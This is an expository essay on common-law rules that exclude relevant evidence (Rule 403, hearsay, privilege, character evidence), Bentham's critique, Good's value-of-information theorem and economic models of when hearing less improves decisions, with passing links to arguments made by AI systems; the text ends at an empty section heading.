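# Rules of Evidence That Keep Relevant Information from Decision-Makers, and What They Suggest for Arguments Made by AI Systems

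## What courts refuse to hear, and why it is puzzling

The law of evidence governs what information a court may use when it decides what happened. It is most elaborate in the common-law countries, which are England and places such as the United States and Canada that took their legal systems from England. Judges there apply exclusionary rules, which keep juries from hearing a good deal of information that bears on the very question they must answer. *Evidence Law and the Jury* (Dufraimont, 2008), which surveys scholars' explanations for these rules, dates the modern system to roughly the last three centuries and adds that lawyers from continental Europe find it difficult to understand. The rules are also newly relevant because people now make decisions after listening to AI systems that argue well, and these people too may have reason to leave some arguments unheard.

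A man on trial for burglary in a Canadian court has two earlier burglary convictions, which nobody disputes. If he neither testifies nor claims to be of good character, the jury will reach its verdict without learning of them. Most people trying to decide whether he did it would ask about his past early on, and reasonably so, because a man who has committed two burglaries is more likely to have committed a third than a man picked at random. If he does testify, the prosecutor may usually bring up the convictions, but the jurors may use them only to judge whether he is an honest witness, not to infer that he has probably committed burglary again. Canadian judges have defended this restriction on the ground that a jury would be strongly inclined to draw that inference.

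### Who does what at a trial

In a common-law trial the parties, through their lawyers, find the evidence, choose what to present and settle which points are in dispute. The judge is fairly passive, more so than a judge in continental Europe, but acts as a gatekeeper by ruling on whether contested evidence is admitted. The fact-finder then decides what happened. In serious criminal cases the fact-finder is often a jury of ordinary citizens. In most Canadian criminal trials it is the judge alone, which lawyers call a bench trial.

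Jurors deliberate in secret and give no reasons. In Canada, an appeal court can overturn a jury's conviction for an error of fact only if the verdict was unreasonable. Mistakes in the jury room are therefore hard to detect and even harder to correct, which helps explain why judges do so much of their work before the jurors hear anything.

A judge first considers whether evidence is relevant. Under Federal Rule 401, which applies in the federal courts of the United States, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to raise or lower the probability of a fact that matters to the outcome of the case (Indiana University, *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence*). A 1977 committee comment on Minnesota's version of the rule, published by the Minnesota Legislature, describes the test as one of logic and accepts even a slight tendency. Evidence that should raise the probability of guilt from 20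 to 21 percent is therefore relevant, as is evidence that should raise it from 20 to 90 percent. The two differ in probative value, meaning how much an item of evidence should change the probability of a disputed fact. The burglar's old convictions easily pass the relevance test, even if one thinks their probative value is low.

Evidence is admissible if the fact-finder may receive it. Pace University's *Federal Rule of Evidence 401*, a law-school guide for advocates, warns against confusing admissibility with weight, which is how much the evidence counts. The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, and the fact-finder then decides how much weight to give it, if any.

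The default favours admission. Under Rule 402, relevant evidence comes in unless the Constitution, a federal statute, the evidence rules themselves or another rule from the Supreme Court provides otherwise, and irrelevant evidence never comes in. Scholars call the background norm "free proof", and James Bradley Thayer, the American scholar who did most to shape the modern subject, treated the rules of evidence as a mixed bag of exceptions to it. Five of those exceptions, or families of exceptions, matter most here:

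- Under Federal Rule 403, a judge may keep out evidence when the danger that it will inflame or mislead the jury substantially outweighs its probative value.
- Hearsay, a statement that someone made outside the hearing and that a party offers to prove that what it says is true, stays out unless an exception covers it.
- Expert testimony reaches the fact-finder only if the judge first accepts it as reliable enough, and machine output increasingly raises the same question.
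- Under the suppression rule, which American lawyers call "the exclusionary rule", a court may refuse evidence because officials obtained it improperly, for instance by an unlawful search.
- A judge may not ordinarily discuss a case with one side without the other's knowledge or presence, a kind of communication that lawyers call ex parte contact.

Courts also regulate evidence without excluding it. Judges warn juries about certain kinds of testimony, and sometimes admit an item for one purpose but forbid its use for another, as with the burglar who takes the stand.

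### Accuracy and other goals

In *Evidence Law Adrift* (1997), Mirjan Damaška, a comparative lawyer who trained in continental Europe and taught in the United States, divided the exclusions into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. Intrinsic exclusions are supposed to make the verdict more accurate. They include the hearsay rule and the limits on evidence of bad character and on unreliable experts. Extrinsic exclusions, such as the suppression rule, serve some other goal, and courts accept a loss of accuracy to achieve it.

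Privileges are also extrinsic exclusions. A privilege is a right to keep a communication out of court, and the best-known one covers what clients tell their lawyers. If the burglar admitted everything to his lawyer, the prosecutor could not make the lawyer repeat it in court, even if no better evidence existed. In a 1991 case that Dufraimont cites, the Supreme Court of Canada said that courts exclude such communications for overriding policy reasons, not because they are irrelevant. The legal system depends on clients speaking freely to their lawyers, and clients who feared disclosure would hold back.

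Imagining a fact-finder who never errs helps tell the two kinds apart. That person could hear about the burglar's convictions and give them the weight they deserve, so there would be no reason to hide them, but there would still be a reason to keep the lawyer silent. Some rules don't fit neatly into either kind. Courts exclude coerced confessions both because they may be false and because officials should not extract them. Defenders of the lawyer–client privilege sometimes claim that it helps accuracy over the long run, since clients who confide in their lawyers give them more to work with. Private contact with a judge is also hard to classify, because the judge may be misled when no one is there to reply, and the absent party has a grievance even if the judge was not misled.

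Extrinsic exclusions are easy to explain. A society that values privacy or decent policing will sometimes accept a worse verdict to protect them. Intrinsic exclusions are puzzling because the judge withholds relevant information from the jury to help it find the truth. Edmund Morgan, a twentieth-century American evidence scholar, complained of "limits which no one, layman or scientist, in search for the truth would tolerate".

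### Bentham's case for admitting nearly everything

The most famous attack on these limits came from the English philosopher and law reformer Jeremy Bentham, in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). He held that a court should exclude evidence only when the delay and expense of obtaining it are likely to outweigh its value. He wanted to replace the system of procedure that English lawyers had built with a "natural" one that had no technical rules. In *Evaluation of Evidence*, Damaška credits Bentham's critique with starting the nineteenth-century English debate over whether law should regulate fact-finding at all.

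Bentham's position was less absolute than its reputation. In *The Works, Volume VI* (1843), he allowed that delay, expense and "vexation", the burden that giving evidence lays on people, could each justify exclusion, depending on the circumstances. But he held that the fear that evidence would deceive could never justify it, whether that fear arose from a witness's feeble mind, bad character or stake in the result. He called exclusion on that ground a "False Security against Deception". The point about a witness's stake mattered in practice because English courts of his day barred people with a financial interest in a case from testifying in it, which excluded many of those who knew most about what had happened.

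Bentham proposed that courts admit suspicious evidence and handle it with care instead of excluding it. Witnesses would face questioning, counter-evidence, publicity and punishment for lying. Judges would have cautionary instructions on weighing evidence, which Bentham preferred to "unbending Rules". Courts would also record the cases in which they had received suspicious evidence. This was sensible because it would have let later lawmakers compare the deceptions people feared with those that actually occurred.

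Bentham's most pointed argument concerned the jury itself. If any task belongs to jurors, he argued, it is judging the probability of evidence. If they cannot do that even with the judge's advice, "what is it they are fit to be trusted with?" On that view, it would be better to have no juries at all. Anyone who defends both the jury and the rules that keep evidence from it needs to answer this argument.

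Bentham attacked the lawyer–client privilege with equal vigour. Its defenders argue that if lawyers could testify against their clients, clients would stop confiding in them. In a passage of the *Rationale* that Harvard Wiki reprints, Bentham accepts this prediction but asks what harm would follow. "The man by the supposition is guilty", he writes, and if he is not, the lawyer has nothing to betray. This argument works well for a client who has confessed, but badly for an innocent client with an awkward fact to hide, such as having stood outside the house on the night of the burglary. His lawyer would have something to betray, and if the client hides the fact from his lawyer, he loses the help of the person best placed to explain it. Yet Bentham would have protected what a Catholic tells a priest in confession, so he did accept that some confidences should be kept from the courts.

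His larger argument assumes that fact-finders who hear weak or inflammatory evidence, with a suitable warning, will give it close to its proper weight. Research can test this assumption, but for a long time his opponents mostly denied it without evidence.

### Distrust of juries and distrust of lawyers

Thayer called the law of evidence "the child of the jury", and for most of the twentieth century lawyers explained its rules by saying that jurors are amateurs, who overrate some kinds of proof. The historian John Langbein has given this theory its best historical support. English judges could fine or imprison jurors for a verdict until a case of 1670 ended the practice, and for decades afterwards they could still reject a verdict, argue with the jurors and send them back to deliberate again. Judges lost most of these powers between the middle of the eighteenth century and the late nineteenth,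 and the rules of evidence grew up over much the same period. Langbein argues that judges who could no longer correct a bad verdict turned to controlling what evidence jurors heard.

The rival account attributes the rules to how lawyers behave. Lawyers try to win, and apart from prosecutors, who have a duty to seek justice, they owe the court no general duty to bring out the truth. A witness who helps neither side may never appear, and a lawyer may prefer a likeable witness who repeats a story to an unimpressive one who saw the events. Morgan argued for this explanation in the 1930s, and Dale Nance later developed it into the claim that the rules push each side to produce the best evidence available.

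The hearsay rule fits the account based on lawyers better, though lawyers often cite it as the classic protection for gullible juries. The judges who shaped it in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries worried that the absent speaker had taken no oath and faced no cross-examination, and few of them mentioned the weaknesses of jurors. Edward Imwinkelried offers a third theory, that the rules arose from fear of perjury. The theory has some support, since eighteenth-century English courts convicted innocent people on the word of witnesses who stood to collect rewards. But perjury does harm when jurors fail to notice it or lawyers cannot expose it, so this theory tends to become a version of the other two.

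Dufraimont concludes that no single principle accounts for the rules, because judges made them piecemeal in response to different troubles. More usefully, she answers Bentham's challenge with research suggesting that jurors are generally good at judging evidence but bad at particular parts of it, whereas he assumed they were either fit or unfit. In a large study of American criminal trials in the 1950s, judge and jury agreed on the verdict 75 percent of the time, and the jury was usually more lenient when they differed. The study could not show which of them was right, so it is weak evidence of accuracy, but later work has also found that the strength of the evidence influences verdicts more than anything else.

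False confessions contributed to 27 percent of the wrongful convictions in the first 130 American cases in which DNA testing cleared the prisoner, and mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 78 percent. People find it hard to believe that anyone would confess falsely without torture. The 130 cases are a selected group, so we can't tell from them how often juries go wrong overall, but they do show that jurors have repeatedly believed both kinds of false evidence. Canadian courts exclude involuntary confessions, but for disputed eyewitness identification they require the judge to caution the jury, which is close to what Bentham recommended.

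Another difficulty for the explanation based on juries is that juries now decide very few cases. They account for less than 1 percent of criminal cases in Canada, by a count from around 2001, and most American prosecutions end in a plea bargain. Lempert, in *Damaška*, a review of *Evidence Law Adrift*, reports the book's claim that the decline of the jury trial strips the rules of their theoretical base and may leave them forgotten. Dufraimont leaves open whether scholars should keep giving the jury so much attention, but she argues that a rule aimed at the weaknesses of jurors may also correct for those of a judge who sits alone. Her reasons are that legislatures and appeal courts write most of the rules, that the rules bind trial judges as well as jurors, and that judges probably make some of the same mistakes. She admits that the last point is speculative, because researchers have studied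 jurors at length and trial judges hardly at all.

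## When hearing less leads to better decisions

Bentham's view that courts should hear nearly everything has a mathematical counterpart. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. The proof assumes conditions that trials often don't meet, and economists and legal scholars have modeled what happens when those conditions fail. In several of these models a court decides better when it hears less, though the models differ on why and on which evidence the court should refuse.

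### Good's theorem

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces Good's note to a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor may know only that a champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse, or may know that and much else. Each body of evidence gives Eclipse some probability of winning, and on the theory Ayer was attacking, both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence. It is then hard to say why the bettor should prefer the better-informed one. Good answered that using it leads to better decisions on average.

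Suppose a woman must choose an act without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Write P(H) for the probability she gives to hypothesis H, and u(A, H) for how good the result is if she chooses act A and H is true. If she decides now, the best she can expect is

Decide now = max_A Σ_H P(H) u(A, H)

She could instead make an observation first. Write P(E|H) for the probability of outcome E if H is true. Once she sees the outcome she will pick the best act in the light of it, so her expectation before looking is the average of those best results. After a step that uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, this comes to

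Look first = Σ_E max_A Σ_H P(H) P(E|H) u(A, H)

For any hypothesis the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to 1, so the value of deciding now equals

Decide now = max_A Σ_E Σ_H P(H) P(E|H) u(A, H)

The last two expressions differ only in the order of "max" and the sum over outcomes. Choosing the best act separately for each outcome can't do worse than choosing one act for all of them, because someone who looks first can still do whatever she would have done without looking. She gains nothing only if the same act would be best whatever she saw.

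The theorem holds on average, so a true piece of information can still lead a perfect reasoner to the wrong answer in a particular case. Good also applied it to evidence a person already holds, by counting a search of one's own records as a new observation. It therefore covers a judge with a document on her desk as well as a detective deciding whether to search a flat. Earlier, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note of the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

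In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. Looking must cost nothing and must not change the facts, as Costello does in an old comedy film when he checks that his only match is dry by lighting it. The person must also be certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly and then act on them. Skyrms's counterexamples are a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who reasons perfectly and then picks the worst option. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly for what choosing it would indicate, but this has little bearing on trials.

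Skyrms then shows that the proof otherwise requires only that the person trust the beliefs she is about to form. This means she expects the things she ends up 80 percent sure of to be true 80 percent of the time. It doesn't matter how the new information arrives, or whether she could put it into words.

That trust can be misplaced. The theorem uses the person's own probabilities to measure the benefit of looking at more evidence, so a listener who is easily misled and doesn't know it will also conclude that he should hear everything. Someone else has to make the case for keeping something from him, or he has to make it himself when he sees his weakness more clearly.

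### Evidence the listener misreads

An invented example shows when misreading evidence does enough damage to justify excluding it. A piece of evidence turns up in 60 percent of cases where a claim is true and 30 percent of cases where it is false. It is twice as probable if the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 2. A listener should therefore multiply the odds that the claim is true by 2. Suppose one listener instead multiplies them by 10, and finds for the claim whenever he thinks it more than 50 percent probable.

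Suppose the rest of the evidence makes the claim 15 percent probable. If the judge excludes the item, the listener always rejects the claim and is wrong 15 percent of the time. If the judge admits it, a listener who sees it raises the probability to about 64 percent and accepts the claim, when the correct probability is 26 percent and the listener should reject the claim. Out of 1,000 such cases, 150 claims are true, and the item appears in 90 of them, so admitting it corrects 90 mistakes. But it also appears in 255 of the 850 cases with false claims, and the listener wrongly accepts all of them. The error rate rises from 15 to 31.5 percent.

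If the rest of the evidence instead makes the claim 40 percent probable, excluding the item leads to the wrong verdict 40 percent of the time, and admitting it 34 percent, even though the listener misreads it just as badly. Someone who read the item correctly would also have crossed the 50 percent line, to 57 percent, so the misreading makes the listener far too confident but doesn't change his verdict.

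Excluding the item helps, then, only when the misreading changes the decision. With these numbers, that happens when the other evidence puts the claim between about 9 and 33 percent. Below that range, even a listener who misreads the item isn't persuaded, and above it he is right to be persuaded. Admitting the item does the most harm near the bottom of the range, where the other evidence is weakest. At 10 percent, it roughly triples the error rate. A higher standard of proof moves the range upwards. If the listener must be 90 percent sure, as a juror in a criminal trial might have to be, the item does harm when the other evidence puts the claim between about 47 and 82 percent, which includes many cases that a prosecutor would think worth bringing.

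The risk that listeners will give evidence too little weight is not a reason to exclude it. Someone who reads the ratio as 1.5 will sometimes fail to change his mind when he should, but the evidence will never lead him to change it wrongly, so he does at least as well with the item as without it. A warning can also prevent all the harm without making the listener accurate. At 15 percent, lowering his reading from 10 to 5 is enough. This is the best argument for Bentham's preference for cautionary instructions, provided that jurors respond to them.

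To use exclusion well, a gatekeeper needs to know how strong the other evidence is. Suppose that, without a particular item of evidence, decisions would be wrong 15 percent of the time in half of all cases and 40 percent of the time in the other half. Always admitting the item gives 32.75 percent errors, always excluding it gives 27.5, and deciding case by case gives 24.5. A blanket rule of exclusion can therefore beat free admission and still keep out useful evidence. The example can't show whether any real category of evidence is like this, because that depends on how far actual jurors misread it, which only experiments can measure.

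### Evidence that takes effort to understand

Even jurors who reason perfectly may decide better with less evidence if thinking takes effort. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) describes a juror who must decide whether a car in an accident was going faster than 50 miles per hour. Before hearing any evidence, the juror thinks every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A correct ruling gives him a payoff of 0, and a wrong one gives him −100.

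The juror can examine two items of evidence. The easy one takes 5 units of mental effort and reveals whether the speed was between 0 and 20. The hard one takes 35 and reveals whether it was between 10 and 50. Society wants a correct ruling, however much effort it takes the juror.

| What the juror studies | Juror's expected payoff | Society's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy item only | −35 | −30 |
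| Hard item only | −45 | −10 |
| Both | −40 | 0 |
| Neither | −50 | −50 |

In the first row, there is a one in five chance that the easy item shows the car was going below 20, and then the juror rules correctly. Otherwise the speed was between 20 and 100. It exceeded 50 with probability five eighths, so he rules that the car was speeding and is wrong three times in eight. Overall he is wrong 30 percent of the time (four fifths of three eighths), for an expected loss of 30, and the effort of studying the item adds 5. The hard item leaves him wrong only when the speed was below 10, which is 10 percent of the time, but the effort of studying it adds 35. The two items together show whether the car was speeding.

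If the judge admits both items, the juror studies only the easy one, and 30 percent of rulings are wrong. If the judge excludes the easy item, the juror must choose between studying the hard one, at −45, and guessing, at −50. He studies the hard one, and errors fall to 10 percent. Nothing was wrong with the excluded evidence, and the juror would have read it correctly, but it was good enough that studying further wasn't worth the effort to him.

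Improving evidence can even make verdicts less accurate. Suppose the easy item reveals only whether the speed was below 10. The juror learns so little from it that he studies the other item too and never errs. If the easy item is refined so that it also identifies speeds between 10 and 20, he stops after studying it, as in the earlier example, and the judge's best response is to exclude it and accept a 10 percent error rate. Similarly, a jury that is better at interpreting evidence may reach worse verdicts because it is satisfied sooner and stops studying.

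Exclusion can't help, however, when studying more items doesn't become disproportionately tiring and the items are complements, meaning that each becomes more useful alongside the others. A key found on the suspect and a photograph of the lock it fits are complements. A toll-booth record and a parking ticket that both place the suspect's car in New York are substitutes, since either makes the other less worth studying. Lester and colleagues suggest that this explains why exclusion for unfair prejudice is found mainly in common-law countries. There the two sides offer rival stories, with plenty of substitutes between them, whereas a continental judge who gathers the evidence alone is more likely to assemble one coherent account. They offer no data from either kind of court to support this conjecture.

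Lester and colleagues support their central assumption with laboratory research showing that reasoning is tiring and that people ration it. This falls well short of showing that jurors choose among exhibits as the model's juror does. The model also assumes that the judge knows roughly how informative and how laborious each item is for the jury, and small mistakes about this matter. If the hard item took 41 units of effort instead of 35, the juror would guess once the easy item was excluded, and exclusion would raise errors from 30 to 50 percent. Because their results are sensitive to such details, Lester and colleagues argue for giving judges wide discretion, as Rule 403 does. But how well that discretion works depends on how accurately the judge can predict what will tire a jury.

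In *Inefficient Evidence*, Stein (2013) also argues from cost, but his concern is the cost to the legal system as a whole. He wants the rules of evidence to minimise the sum of the harm done by mistaken findings and the expense of avoiding them. He argues that courts handling millions of cases should not spend more effort assessing evidence than its contribution to accuracy is worth.

To identify such evidence, Stein asks what range of probabilities it could reasonably support. The average of that range is its signal, and the distance from the average to either end is its noise. An official weather report on the depth of snow might support probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which makes the signal eight times the noise. An alibi from the defendant's brother, who has three perjury convictions, might support 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The signal is weak but still twice the noise, so Stein would have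 courts admit the testimony and let the jury discount it. He would exclude a murder trial witness's report that a friend told her the defendant did it. Nobody knows the friend's motives or what he saw, so the probability could be anywhere from near 0 to near 1, and the noise is about as large as the signal. Stein makes an exception for criminal defendants who have nothing better to offer.

The account is partly right about hearsay, which does tend to be hard to evaluate as well as weak. But the ratio is a poor measure. If the alibi has a probability of 0.1 to 0.3 of being true, its probability of being false is 0.7 to 0.9, and the same testimony scores 2 or 8 depending on which range is used. More seriously, the reasoner in Good's theorem can handle a wide range of possible probabilities by taking the average. If the friend's report raises the probability of guilt from 10 percent to an average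 of 50, she has learned a great deal. Wide ranges justify exclusion only if thinking about them takes a lot of effort or if people average them badly, and the ratio measures neither. Stein assigns his figures by judgment, so they illustrate his argument but don't test it.

### Evidence that an interested party selects

The reasoner in Good's theorem gets her evidence from nature, while jurors see what parties with a stake in the verdict choose to show them. The theorem can still hold in court, because a listener who knows how a party chooses its evidence can allow for the choice. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2017) considers what happens when the listener is wrong about how the party chooses.

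In one example, someone robbed a shop at 10:00 p.m., and the defendant may have a surveillance video that shows him at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. He could have driven to the shop in time to rob it, so the video is only modest evidence of innocence. At face value, its strength depends on how much more often innocent defendants have such a video than guilty ones. But the choice to show it may also be evidence, if guilty and innocent defendants differ in how readily they would show it. A careful robber, for example, might have walked past the camera on purpose to create an alibi.

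Some made-up figures show how badly this can go. Suppose 60 percent of innocent defendants and 50 percent of guilty ones have the video. The jury believes that innocent defendants who have it always produce it and that guilty ones do so one time in five. If so, an innocent defendant is six times as likely as a guilty one to produce a video (60 percent against 10). In fact, the innocent fear that the video will look like a contrived alibi and produce it only one time in five, while the guilty expect it to work and always produce it. A guilty defendant is therefore about four times as likely as an innocent one to produce a video (50 percent against 12). A jury that began at even odds would become 86 percent confident of innocence, when the correct figure is 19 percent.

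Everyone in this story acts rationally on their beliefs about the others, and the jury applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the beliefs don't match. Game theorists usually assume that players are in equilibrium, meaning that each correctly anticipates what the others do. Bull and Watson doubt that this holds at a trial, since most jurors don't hear cases routinely and many litigants have little experience of court. They therefore ask whether evidence helps under every way that rational people could behave.

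The answer depends on how much the defendant knows beyond what the evidence proves. If he knows a lot more, the video misleads under some patterns of behaviour, and the potential loss is larger than anything its face value could contribute. If he knows little more, the only possible pattern is that defendants produce favourable evidence whenever they have it and juries read it correctly. Strong evidence is also safer. If 90 percent of innocent defendants had the video and only 1 percent of guilty ones did, it would still point towards innocence even if most of the innocent hid theirs. Bull and Watson conclude that a court may do well to exclude weak evidence of this kind, or to admit one item only together with another that supports it. They see this as supporting Rule 403 and Rule 404, which generally bars evidence of a person's character offered to show that he acted in line with it.

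They show that rational people could be misled in this way, but not that juries often are. In their basic model, one litigant faces a jury, and no opponent points out that a robber might have wanted to be filmed. Real trials have an opponent, and defendants have lawyers who know from other trials how juries tend to interpret a video. Both facts should bring beliefs closer together than in the model, though nobody can say by how much.

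Selecting which facts to share can leave a listener less informed even when it doesn't deceive him. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a speaker who holds many true but imprecise facts and can pass on only one. In its example, a politician wants an investor to be optimistic about the economy, so he picks a flattering figure on jobs. The investor expects this bias and corrects for it, so on average the politician doesn't shift his beliefs. But extreme facts are less informative than typical ones, so the investor learns less than he could have. In some conditions he would do better to listen to a like-minded person who knows a single fact than to an expert who knows hundreds but has a different agenda. He still learns something from the expert, so the model gives him a reason to choose his sources carefully but not to refuse to listen.

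### Rules that change conduct outside the courtroom

All these models take the events in dispute as fixed. Leubsdorf, in *Evidence Law as a System of Incentives*, observes that people often assess evidence rules in a similar way, from the viewpoint of a judge deciding whether to admit an item at trial, when the events are already over. But people who know what evidence courts will hear may act differently beforehand, so the rule can change the facts, much as Costello did with his match.

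Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, argues for treating trials as part of how the law influences everyday behaviour. He had applied this view to character evidence in a 2001 article. As Lester and colleagues summarise the argument, punishment should ideally depend on things a potential wrongdoer can affect by what he does now. A burglar can't change his old convictions, so if they help to convict him whether or not he commits the next burglary, he has less reason to refrain from it.

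More accurate verdicts can therefore come with weaker deterrence. Suppose that, without his record, a man like this faces a 50 percent chance of conviction if he is guilty and 5 percent if he is innocent. With it, the chances are 60 and 25 percent. If four in five of the people with records who come to trial are guilty, admitting the record raises the share of correct verdicts from 59 to 63 percent. But committing the burglary then raises his chance of conviction by only 35 points instead of 45, so he has less reason to avoid the crime. A legislator who cared mostly about preventing burglaries might exclude the record even though admitting it would make verdicts more accurate.

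As Lester and colleagues point out, this argument suits a firm rule better than a discretionary one, because people can't respond to an exclusion they can't predict. It therefore fits Rule 404 better than Rule 403. It also assumes that potential offenders have some idea of what juries hear, which seems optimistic for a rule with so many exceptions. The figures above are invented, and we can't tell from the argument alone whether the effect on burglars is large enough to measure.

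Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, describe how deterrence can have a side effect on well-meaning people. A doctor considering a risky operation has a test result, which a court could later inspect, and her own impression from examining the patient, which it could not. Some doctors want to operate only when it will help, while others like to operate regardless. If an operation fails, a court looks at the test result and punishes the doctor if it suspects she is the kind who likes to operate regardless. This can have a chilling effect, in which good doctors follow the test against their better judgment because a failure would be hard to defend.

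Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that a more accurate test can make this worse. Suppose an operation is as likely to help as to harm, with a gain of 1 for success and a loss of 1 for failure. A doctor's own impression, which is right 80 percent of the time, favours operating, but a test that is right 70 percent of the time advises against it. The operation would succeed with probability 63 percent, so she should go ahead. If failure always brought a penalty on top of the loss, she would still operate for any penalty up to about 0.71. If the test were instead right 75 percent of the time, operating would still be the right decision, with a 57 percent chance of success, but she would decline to operate once the penalty exceeded 0.33.

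The law needs a penalty of about 1.11 with the old test, and 1.08 with the new one, to stop the doctor who likes operating when both the test and his own impression are against it. The better test therefore makes him barely easier to deter, while making the good doctor much easier to frighten. By contrast, improving what only the doctor can see always leads to better decisions overall.

The court in the model always sees the test results, and only their accuracy and the maximum penalty vary, so none of this shows that courts should refuse to look at them. If a test were never wrong, the doctor's own impression would add nothing, so the harm comes from partial improvements in accuracy, and the theorem doesn't indicate how common those are in medicine or anywhere else. But the theorem does show that a court can't judge evidence only by how well it helps to reconstruct the past, because people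 will have acted with that evidence in mind.

### Committing to a rule in advance

The rules of evidence bind judges before anyone knows what a particular party will offer. In economic terms, the listener commits to a way of responding before the persuader decides what to supply. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, study what a listener should commit to when he doesn't know exactly what the persuader wants or what evidence she could produce.

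For example, a foundation receives 100 applications, of which 20 deserve money. It relies on an agency to screen them, and the agency wants more grants to go out. If the foundation funds any application with at least an even chance of being deserving, the agency can design a test that passes the 20 good applications along with 20 bad ones. Each application that passes then has exactly an even chance of being deserving. The foundation funds all 40 and makes 20 mistakes, as many as if it had ignored the agency and funded nothing. It made the best decision given each test result, yet gained nothing from the screening. Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, a listener who always takes the best action given the evidence he has loses the entire value of full information.

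Their solution is a quota. The foundation announces that it will fund 20 applications whatever the screening shows, and will use the results only to decide which ones. The agency can no longer increase the number of grants, so if it cares at all whether they go to the right applicants, it has an incentive to design the most informative test it can. Their own main example is a chief executive who dismisses a tenth of each division regardless of its managers' evaluations, and uses the evaluations only to decide who goes.

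A quota causes its own mistakes. If 30 applications are good one year, the foundation will turn ten of them away. Bergemann and colleagues separate this decision loss, which comes from acting against the evidence, from agency loss, which comes from the persuader choosing to supply poor evidence. They find that the best rule is always some quota, which accepts decision loss in order to remove agency loss completely, rather than balancing the two. This holds whether the listener wants to maximise his worst-case result or to minimise the worst shortfall against what he could have achieved with full knowledge. A harsher rule, which punishes the persuader for supplying anything but the best available evidence, also works if the listener knows exactly what she wants and can produce. If he is mistaken about either, his losses under that rule can be very large.

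The result requires a persuader who shares the listener's aims to some degree. An agency that didn't care who received the money would have no reason to screen well under a quota. The persuader's bias can be of any size, but it must concern which actions the listener takes and not the facts behind them. The listener must also be able to see how she designed her test, which a court rarely can when a party prepares for trial. Quotas are also a poor fit for verdicts, because a court that decided in advance to convict a tenth of its defendants would deny each of them a decision on his own case.

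In another group of models, the listener gains nothing from commitment. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one of them. Suppose each fact is a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the request is justified if the two scores add up to at least 1. If the listener always checks the first score and accepts when it is at least one half, he is wrong a quarter of the time. If he instead lets the speaker choose which score to reveal and accepts when it is at least two thirds, he is wrong a sixth of the time.

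The listener doesn't need to announce this rule in advance. A speaker will reveal the higher of the two scores. If that score is 0.8, the listener knows that the other lies between 0 and 0.8. The request is justified if the other score is at least 0.2, which has a probability of 75 percent. The same calculation gives exactly 50 percent when the revealed score is two thirds. A listener who had promised nothing and did what seemed best after hearing the score would therefore use the same threshold.

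Haghtalab and colleagues report that this holds throughout Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 model and in a later one from 2008, in which the speaker must choose a single piece of hard evidence. They add that the speaker in these models cares only about the listener's decision, not about the truth. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) ask which facts persuade a listener who can take in only some of what the speaker knows. Some of their later work does include commitment. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, the listener first announces a codex, a set of conditions that the speaker's account must satisfy, and is then bound by it.

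The two sets of results differ mainly in what the persuader controls. Glazer and Rubinstein's speaker has facts he can't alter and chooses which to reveal. The agency that screens applications decides what evidence will exist, and a rule announced beforehand can influence that decision. Litigants both choose among existing facts and create new evidence. They can't change what a surveillance camera recorded, but they decide which experts to hire, which tests to commission and how long to rehearse a witness. If the models are a fair guide, a court gains most from binding itself in advance where the parties create the evidence, and little where they only choose among existing facts that the court can check.

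## Evidence that inflames or is given too much weight

Judges rarely know how much jurors will misread a piece of evidence or how strong the rest of the case will be when they rule on whether to admit it. American federal judges rely on a broad balancing test, Rule 403, and on narrower rules about character and past crimes that decide part of the question in advance. Courts also limit what lawyers may say in argument, and in 2025 two courts had to respond to AI-generated speakers.

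### How a judge applies Rule 403

Once evidence passes the relevance test, the judge looks for six dangers. The evidence might unfairly prejudice the jury, confuse the issues, mislead the jurors, cause undue delay, waste time or needlessly repeat other proof. The first three lead to mistakes, and the last three burden the court. Bentham would object only to the first three as reasons to exclude evidence.

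All good evidence against a party hurts that party, and that harm is no reason to exclude it. The committee that drafted the rule defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", usually an emotional one. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the leading Supreme Court case on the rule, the majority described several ways a past crime can have this effect. A juror may reason that someone who did one bad thing has a bad character and so probably did this one too. The juror may want to lock up a dangerous person even if that person is innocent this time. Or the juror may feel that a wrongful conviction matters less when the defendant already has a record.

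Only the juror who reasons from character changes his estimate of the probability of guilt, like the listener who misread the evidence in the earlier example. The others lower the probability they require to convict. A juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if he is more than 90 percent sure of guilt. If the defendant's record makes him think it is only three times as bad, that threshold falls to 75 percent. A juror who is 80 percent sure would then switch from acquitting to convicting without having misjudged the evidence.

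Evidence can be excluded only if its danger substantially outweighs its probative value, so it is admissible when the two are equal and even when the danger is somewhat greater. The rule also leaves the final choice to the judge, who "may" exclude evidence that fails the test.

An appeal court overturns the trial judge's balancing only if he abused his discretion, and it assesses the ruling by what he knew at the time. It might therefore uphold opposite rulings by two judges on the same photograph. Even if a judge did abuse his discretion, the conviction may stand if the error was harmless.

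### A less inflammatory substitute

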